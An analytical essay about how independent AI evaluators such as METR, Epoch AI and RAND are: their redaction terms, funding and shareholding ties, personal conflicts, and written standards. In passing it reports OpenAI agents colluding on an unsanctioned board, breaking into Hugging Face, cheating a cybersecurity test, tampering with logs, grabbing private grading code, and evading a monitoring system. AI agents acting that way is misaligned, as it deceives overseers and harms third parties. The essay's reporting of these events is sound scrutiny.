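| Engagement | What METR had | Time | Payment | Company's control | What METR could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2022–23 | Early versions of GPT-4, without fine-tuning | Before release | Computing credits | Non-disclosure agreement covering all findings | Nothing without permission |
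| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Unreleased model, checklist answers | Before release | No fee | Approval of the whole text | That OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Sabotage report review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, interviews | Several rounds of drafts | No fee | Anthropic redacted its own report and withheld its checklist answers | Whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they mattered |
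| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Best internal models and private information | 16 February to 16 March | No fee | Redaction of its own information; silent exit; no approval of the text | Redactions METR judged highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A "relatively lightweight" review | No fee | Veto, and redaction of any part | That Anthropic made none |
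| Research-speed assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October | Free tokens | Redaction of non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

METR's rights to publish have grown much faster than its power to overrule a redaction, which it has never had.

### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large assessment under METR's new rules on redactions. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR researchers just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen people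 at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to them. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own tests. In the GPT-4 pilot, METR could run the model but had no right to publish its findings, while three years later it could publish its conclusions but ran no tests on the newest models.

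#### The 1.9-fold estimate

The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and could date unreleased models by when most employees first gained access to them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

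The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. When METR changed its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The scores are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

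The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The range is a judgement drawn from redacted evidence as well as the benchmarks. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily grade the answer, and how far it extends to open-ended work is unknown.

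Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That line left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's employees disagreed. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

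Employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates very little weight, which is consistent with its own trial, where programmers overestimated how much AI helped them.

#### The public and private versions

Anthropic had discussed the same question in its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, it reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than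 two".

The public sentence may well have been true. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. But the sentence omitted the company's doubt, and few readers of "not yet" would have guessed that Anthropic thought the pace might already be more than twice the earlier rate because of AI.

The doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has greatly accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

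#### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers accelerate.

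Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. His defence of them has some merit, since publishing a guide to faster AI research would spread what METR worries about. But a company that wanted to protect a commercial lead would offer the same defence, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart.

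METR did not adopt Anthropic's reasoning as its own. It wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about them. A second review is most needed for evidence like this, because another competent team might draw a different conclusion from the same numbers.

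Anthropic also cancelled part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In that part, METR was checking how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR was able to report the cancellation, which would have been harder under the May pilot's silent-exit term. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

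### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can test the models that Anthropic has released. METR did so in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study published two weeks later that used only public models. Other evaluators with enough money could run similar tests, though these abilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the study's full title. Anthropic's own benchmarks have the same problem, because its models now solve so many of the tasks that scores have little room to rise.

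The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in the rate of progress. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts the estimate at about 1.7 using Anthropic's earlier published data and 1.9 when recent internal models are included. METR's report shows where the internal models fall on the trend, but outsiders cannot run them.

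If Anthropic releases these models or later ones, other evaluators can run the benchmarks and see whether the scores agree with METR's trend. That would partly test the speed of improvement, but only months later, when the company will be using newer models.

Outsiders cannot check the causes of the acceleration. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw evidence that the public cannot see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

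People with a legal right to the documents could check these claims. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, wanted Congress to see the full text and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Letting officials or a second evaluator read the text in confidence would also answer McCandlish's objection, because it would not show competitors how to go faster.

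### Criticism and the need for future access

METR acknowledged the argument against its independence in the November assessment, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. If concern about access shaped its findings, they would probably be gentle where a company has most to lose.

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR criticized the staff survey Anthropic relied on for having too few participants, asking questions that were too coarse, and counting one missing answer as a "no". It also wrote that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully, which METR went on to investigate. METR published an updated review of the changes Anthropic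 planned, but recommended that readers use the original review.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the possibility that its models had goals the company did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not. In November, METR judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August report.

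Anthropic kept giving METR more access after the May review. It opened its internal data to METR in August and announced the embedded team in October. Anthropic, at least, did not punish METR in the way critics would predict.

METR has criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

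Yet METR agreed each time, as it had in October 2025, with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, that the risk was low. The simplest explanation is that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and METR's reasons support it. In May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree. In October it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards, which an evaluator that merely wanted to please the company would have praised.

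The November finding is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow down, and had argued that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work on their own successors. A report that Anthropic was accelerating supported his argument, and investors were unlikely to object to products improving twice as fast.

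METR's view that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold ran against Anthropic's interest. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones.

METR does not seem to have been looking for acceleration either. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much, and Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A finding that surprised the people who made it is less likely to reflect their existing beliefs, though colleagues who share an outlook can be surprised in the same direction and still interpret unclear evidence the same way.

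Selection bias is harder to rule out. All the company risk reports that METR has reviewed are Anthropic's, so the company that invites the most scrutiny also receives the most criticism. The published record would also omit any review that a company vetoed and any pilot that it left silently. Anthropic's tolerance of criticism therefore cannot show how other companies would respond. METR could partly address this without naming companies by publishing each year how many evaluations it began and how many ended without a public report.

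## Shared donors, shareholdings and personal ties, 2025 to 2026

METR's contracts determine what a company can remove from a report, but they don't cover who pays METR's staff or where their friends and spouses work. The dispute moved to those matters in September 2026, prompted by *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for each to admit embedded evaluators, so that others could check what it was doing. He named METR as an example and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. He said Anthropic would start at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

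Until then METR had been a research group whose reviews companies could ignore. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators like METR would show whether companies were keeping their promises. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But Washington seemed unlikely to take over soon. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House preferred to let companies find their own solution, so a contest began over which evaluators would be accepted.

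### The case against METR

SE Gyges (2026) complained about METR's independence, staff and authority in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay subtitled "No".

SE Gyges's essay questions METR's independence, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts company staff. SE Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic. The essay suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

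The complaint about staff is that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The complaint about authority is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government.

SE Gyges is right about authority, and Amodei comes close to conceding the point in his later proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could stop a company from expelling its evaluator, but it would do nothing about the evaluator's friends or donors. Whether the staffing complaint is fair depends on the job. Six people inside Anthropic can answer a narrow question about the speed of research, but they can't watch thousands of engineers. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy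 Accenture as evaluators, which spreads the work but doesn't make it compulsory.

Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), had made the argument about money two days before SE Gyges. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures foundation, where they now make up most of the portfolio, and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. Good Ventures, he added, pays for much of the work on AI risk, including organisations that fund METR, and for journalism that warns of AI disaster. If Anthropic failed, he argued, that money would shrink and some of those organisations would close. Bass concluded that METR cannot risk findings that would seriously harm Anthropic, whatever its staff intend, and wrote that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll".

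The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman widened the argument in November, after the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter on how embedded evaluators should work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between investors, companies, charities and evaluators. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that create evaluators, and staff who move between all of them. One example is the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who had worked for OpenAI, for the university centre that Jason Matheny founded before he ran RAND, and for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also supports METR. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors. He expected the reply that some investors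 had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but thought it missed the point, because an evaluator must both be independent and be seen by the public as independent.

Curi reported that people in the White House and some AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. The alternatives have problems too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, but competitors would gain from each other's bad results. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI for paying clients. Accenture became one of Anthropic's evaluators after forming a commercial partnership with the company, under which it trains staff on Claude and sells services built on it.

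### Who holds the Anthropic shares

The best public evidence on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic is a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes it at length. The Times article confirms that the couple invested early, that Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, and that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

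Bass's central claim is partly confirmed. A charity does own the shares, and the transfer date matches the one he gave, but the couple have not said that the charity is Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate because it is their main foundation, though rich donors often have several charitable entities. A private foundation must list its investments in its US tax return, so the Good Ventures return for 2025 would show whether it held the shares.

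Bass's two valuations are consistent with an unchanged stake of about 0.8% in Anthropic, but they don't show that the foundation owns one. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.8% of the company. The same stake would be worth $7.7 billion if Anthropic were worth about $950 billion, close to the trillion dollars SE Gyges gave as its value in September. At the valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion that the Associated Press reported after the first day of trading, the stake would be worth about $14 billion, or slightly less after allowing for new shares.

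The transfer prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from getting richer when Anthropic does well, but Bass did not accuse them of profiting personally. The gains now go to a charity, whose grant budget rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

### How the money reaches each organisation

Epoch AI has the most direct link, because nearly all of its disclosed donations come from Coefficient Giving, which directs Good Ventures' money. The largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, came a month after the quarrel broke out and a month before Anthropic went public. Good Ventures could not have funded it by selling Anthropic shares on the stock market, because they were not yet listed. But a foundation that expects billions from one holding can afford to spend its other assets faster, so the expected gain may still have made the grant larger.

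RAND's link is documented but seems to have weakened. Most of its known AI gifts from Open Philanthropy came before the steepest rise in Anthropic's value. If a fall in Anthropic's shares ended such gifts, RAND could lose some of its AI research, but it would survive because its main income is federal.

METR, the organisation Bass attacked, has the least visible connection to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its current supporters. SE Gyges accepted that METR had mostly cut that tie but pointed to an indirect one, a $10 million contribution from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had given RAND the money on a tacit understanding that it would reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

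The payment alone does not prove that suspicion. RAND and METR were already partners on Canary, so RAND had its own reason to pay. Open Philanthropy's known AI gift was also only a small part of RAND's gift income in fiscal 2025. But $10 million would be almost a third of Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts to RAND, so if the payment came from those gifts, METR was one of their main final recipients. RAND could resolve this by naming the fund it used.

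Bass and SE Gyges both focused on Moskovitz and missed better evidence among METR's other supporters. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in May 2021, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Both organisations support METR and Epoch AI. The trading firm Jane Street, some of whose people donate to METR, invested in Anthropic in 2025. Several of METR's donors therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic at some point, and METR does not list whether they still do.

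METR's ban on gifts from AI companies and their employees does not cover any of this. An early investor who has never worked for Anthropic can give any amount. Still, many of METR's other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, do not depend on Anthropic for their money. If Anthropic collapsed, METR would lose some income but would probably survive, which contradicts Bass's strongest claim.

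SE Gyges has a better point about METR's free tokens, which would cost it millions of dollars to buy. Some of those tokens are like an auditor's access to the accounts, since METR can't test a model without running it. But METR would otherwise have to pay for the tokens it uses for its own research. Publishing the value of both kinds would show how much of the gift is access and how much is support.

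### What the shareholding could influence

Even if Good Ventures does own the shares and an evaluator knows its future grants depend on them, this would change its findings only if it also believed its report could move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars by enough to affect its own budget. That is far-fetched for most reports, but less so for a finding that could stop a major release or persuade governments to halt development.

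Moskovitz, the donor, told the New York Times that "A.I. is moving too fast" and that Anthropic should slow down. Critics could suspect an evaluator of exaggerating the danger to please him, or of playing it down to protect the value of his former shares.

Bass avoids this problem by arguing that alarming reports also help Anthropic, because they create demand for regulation and for evaluators like METR. But if both alarming and reassuring reports confirm his theory, nothing METR could publish would count against it. He is more convincing when he says that funders with the same worries have built a network in which evaluators, journalists and donors reinforce one another. The funders shared those worries before the shares were worth much. Coefficient Giving's billions in earlier grants also suggest that its grantmaking depends less on Anthropic's later gains than he thinks.

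One version of the shareholding argument is that donors' interests softened METR's work. If so, METR should be most reluctant to reach the conclusions that would hurt Anthropic most. METR has repeatedly agreed that the overall risk was low, which is consistent with both honest judgement and the bias critics suspect. A case in which METR believed a model was too dangerous to release would be a far better test, but none of its published reviews of Anthropic has reached that conclusion.

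### The Hugging Face investigation

The most specific complaint about a personal tie concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, shared methods on an unsanctioned message board, and many of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who were on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

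The findings were unfavorable to the company. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats and tried to tamper with logs. Amodei's essay cited the investigation as a main reason to slow down.

One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once worked at OpenAI. On 9 September, two weeks after the report came out, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. METR's spokesperson told Axios that he joined after the investigation ended.

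METR's answer deals well with the narrow charge. Under US rules for auditors of listed companies, an auditor has a conflict if a close relative sits on the client's board during the audit or the period it covers. The investigation concentrated on 7–13 July, when Christiano was not on the board. But people usually discuss a board seat for some time before they accept it, and an investigator whose spouse was in such talks would already have had a conflict. The important date is therefore when OpenAI first approached Christiano, which METR's answer does not give and which is not public.

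Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That opinion makes it hard to see him as a friend of the company whom an investigator would want to protect. The marriage will matter more from now on, because he oversees safety at a company that METR is likely to evaluate again. The investigator could stay out of that work.

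OpenAI's control over the investigation's scope deserves more attention than the marriage. Greenblatt noted that the company had defined 7–13 July as the period of the incident. By OpenAI's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents built on others' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code. An impartial investigation of one week could therefore still give readers an incomplete account of the month. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but this statement doesn't cover events outside the agreed scope.

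### Colleagues, offices and marriages

Cotra led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving before joining METR, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. SE Gyges sees her move as part of a pattern, because several prominent METR employees came from the grantmaker. Holden Karnofsky ran the grantmaker when it made its 2022 grants to the Alignment Research Center. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. An Anthropic employee moved to METR in 2026.

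For a researcher at an evaluator, hoping for a job at an AI company is a more dangerous tie than having left one, because it gives the researcher a reason to be gentle now. Those who leave a company for an evaluator may keep friends or shares there, but they usually give up pay and influence. METR's disclosure of a team member's declined job offer from Anthropic in November showed that it recognises the danger, at least when there is an actual offer.

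AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. A small field would produce a map like Bak-Coleman's even if every evaluator were honest. The map does not distinguish a decisive link, such as a grant that pays most of a group's salaries, from a former advisory post. Bak-Coleman relied heavily on AI to draw the map and asked readers to report errors.

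The field's small size explains these ties, but they can still do harm. It is harder to write that a company's safety team did poor work when you expect to see its members at lunch. METR's published policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Under its test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the result materially less. The test covers people who work on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman applied it to the whole structure of donors and companies. I think METR would fail that broader test for many readers, although there is very little evidence that the ties changed any finding.

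### Epoch AI, Mechanize and the reserves

In April 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It began by building simulated workplaces in which AI models practise office tasks. Three months earlier, Besiroglu had publicly apologised on Epoch AI's behalf over FrontierMath. Mechanize's investors included Jeff Dean of Google, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic and Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot. TechCrunch later reported that Mechanize was working with Anthropic.

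The move gave critics from the AI safety side a grievance. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch AI for years largely because it worried about AI's dangers, and three of the people it had supported were now trying to speed AI up. Anyone who had relied on their research into AI's economic effects could also wonder whether it had been preparation for a business. The founders had believed, and said publicly, before they left that automation would bring enormous growth. Starting the business was at least consistent with that view, but readers of the earlier work could not have known that the founders might profit from it.

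The same episode counts against Bass's claim that the people in this network form an "ideological monoculture". In the month Mechanize launched, Epoch AI received an $8.5 million grant from a donor whose concerns ran counter to Mechanize's aims. Epoch AI says that some of its projects speed up AI while others slow it down. It also says its staff is divided, and the departures are better evidence of that than any policy could be. They show that any bias in Epoch AI's research did not all favor the donor's views, but they don't show that the research was unbiased.

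Epoch AI's semiconductor and AI stocks create a separate financial interest. It does not name the companies, but they could easily include Alphabet, whose Google DeepMind has paid Epoch AI for evaluations, and, since November 2026, Anthropic. Anthropic's standard for evaluators rules out such shares. Epoch AI could meet that standard and keep its hedge by buying shares only in chip makers, or by excluding any company whose models it tests.

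RAND's personal ties mostly date from the earlier dispute, when Matheny was a trustee at Anthropic. RAND includes a standard notice that its findings need not reflect donors' interests, but it has not otherwise explained how it would handle a donor foundation with a large stake in a company that RAND's research could affect.

### What medicine knows about sponsors

Bak-Coleman compared AI evaluation with the drug industry and linked to a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. The comparison is useful because researchers have measured the effects of sponsorship in medicine. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), compared studies that manufacturers had paid for with other studies. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) looked at payments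 and shareholdings that linked lead investigators to drug makers. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) examined advice, including treatment guidelines and advisory committee reports.

| Research | What it compared | Result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lundh and colleagues | Manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies | Favourable results 1.27 times as often (1.19 to 1.37); favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51) |
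| Ahn and colleagues | 195 drug trials, with and without lead investigators who had financial ties to the maker | 78% positive with ties, 52% without; adjusted odds 3.57 times as high (1.7 to 7.7) |
| Nejstgaard and colleagues | Guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews by authors with and without conflicts | Favourable recommendations 1.26 times as often (1.09 to 1.44) |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 in 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 in 100 company-funded studies would. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, roughly one in five of the favourable company-funded results would not have been favourable without it. Some of the difference may instead arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

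How the bias arose matters more for AI than how large it was. Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded trials were about as sound as other trials on most standard measures of method, and better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. The bias probably came from elsewhere, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor or not publishing bad results. AI companies have similar opportunities when they choose the period an investigation covers or leave a pilot before an evaluator publishes, and a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the finished report.

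The Cochrane result applies best to work that a company buys, such as OpenAI's commissioning of FrontierMath. It applies much less well to METR, whose donors do not make the product, and I know of no medical study of charities whose endowments hold a drug company's shares. The trials with conflicted investigators are closer to METR's personal ties, but most of the investigators' ties were payments such as fees and grants, and friendship might have a weaker or stronger effect. The research on advice is the best match for RAND. Its estimate for advisory committee reports alone was 1.20, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.45, which narrowly includes no effect.

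Nejstgaard and colleagues also reported one study of a conflict of interest that involved no sponsor. Breast cancer guidelines with radiologists among their authors recommended routine screening 2.1 times as often as guidelines without them. This is weak evidence at most, because the study covered only 12 guidelines and the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77. But radiologists who believe in screening resemble AI safety researchers who believe in catastrophic risk, in that both may be right and both chose their profession partly because of what they believe.

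The analogy fails because "favourable" has no clear meaning for AI evaluations. A drug maker wants its drug to work, so researchers can count the results that suit it. A high score for an AI model can help sell the model but also strengthen the case for restricting it. METR's finding that Anthropic was accelerating, for instance, suited both investors and people calling for a slowdown. Without agreement on which result a company wants, researchers can't calculate a ratio like 1.27 for AI evaluators.

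Medicine also has independent trials to compare with sponsored ones, and public registers where researchers record a trial before it starts, so that others notice if the result never appears. METR has published perhaps a dozen assessments, and usually no other group has seen the same evidence. If two evaluators with different donors separately assessed the same unreleased model, readers would learn more about donor bias from comparing the two reports than from any map of the connections between the evaluators.

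## Written rules for independence and their gaps, 2025 to 2026

Readers can rarely compare two evaluators' reports on the same unreleased model, so they rely on the rules that evaluators set for themselves. METR, Epoch AI and RAND all publish such rules. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and RAND helped to found, added a shared standard called AEF-1. A year later Bak-Coleman published a detailed criticism of it.

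### What the three organisations require of themselves

METR's test, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is whether publishing the written details of a conflict would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". Similarly, an auditor of a listed US company isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. METR's wording is stricter, because a tie can reduce trust without making impartial judgement impossible. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, enforces the auditors' test and can refuse accounts audited by a firm that fails it. METR's staff have to predict the outsider's reaction themselves, and people who share a building with AI company employees may be poor judges of how that looks from outside. METR could avoid the guesswork by always publishing the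 written details, though staff might then be less willing to report a romance or a friendship.

METR's rule against taking money from AI companies and their staff leaves less to judgement. But it applies to employees, so a former researcher who still holds valuable shares in a company could apparently donate.

Epoch AI's six questions about a possible partner mostly concern whether the work is worthwhile. They cover editorial independence, price, what Epoch AI can learn from the partner, whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the project will deepen Epoch AI's own understanding, and whether it can publish the results. None covers the partner's stake in the result, or staff who hold shares in the partner or hope to work there.

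In 2024, OpenAI would have done well on nearly all six questions. It made important decisions, had expertise to share, paid, and let Epoch AI publish test results. The FrontierMath dispute arose because OpenAI owned the problems and controlled disclosure, and the questions cover neither issue. After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data access, which addresses the secrecy much better than the questions do.

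RAND's peer review, funder disclosure and conflict screening barely apply to wording that its staff send privately to officials. AEF-1 does not fill that gap because it covers only evaluations of AI systems. Even if the standard had existed in 2023, it would not have covered RAND's advice to the White House that year. It also would not cover a policy study that RAND's president paid for with discretionary gifts.

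### The terms of AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is made up largely of evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, founded the group and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members and records that the European AI Office endorsed the key provisions of the AEF-1 standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which cites the standard, lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce and two METR employees, Charles Foster and Michael Chen, among its authors. METR therefore helped write the standard it uses to report its own independence. The people who know the work best usually write a young profession's first rules, but they are also likely to write rules they can already meet.

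The standard's main provisions on independence are these:

- **Control.** The company whose system is under evaluation must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Policy.** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Disclosure.** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- **Equity.** The evaluator must disclose ownership stakes, including a stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.
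- **Employment.** A checklist question covers staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

AEF-1 does not prohibit the tested company from paying for its evaluation. Transluce's own policy, written to be consistent with the standard, allows paid evaluations.

METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, and METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report included the checklist. Outsiders can see whether an evaluator has filled in the checklist but usually can't test the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) tried to apply AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects. Its researchers had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were confidential. They warned that marking something "not documented" meant only that nobody had reported it.

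### Fees, donations and free computing

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, charges the companies it evaluates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from clients outside the evaluation contract.

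Transluce accepts donations from AI company employees and publishes the total as a share of its revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated on 3 November 2026, OpenAI employees provided 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and Anthropic employees 32%, all as unconditional donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations by the time of the update.

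| Organisation | Money from AI developers | Gifts from their employees | Staff with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
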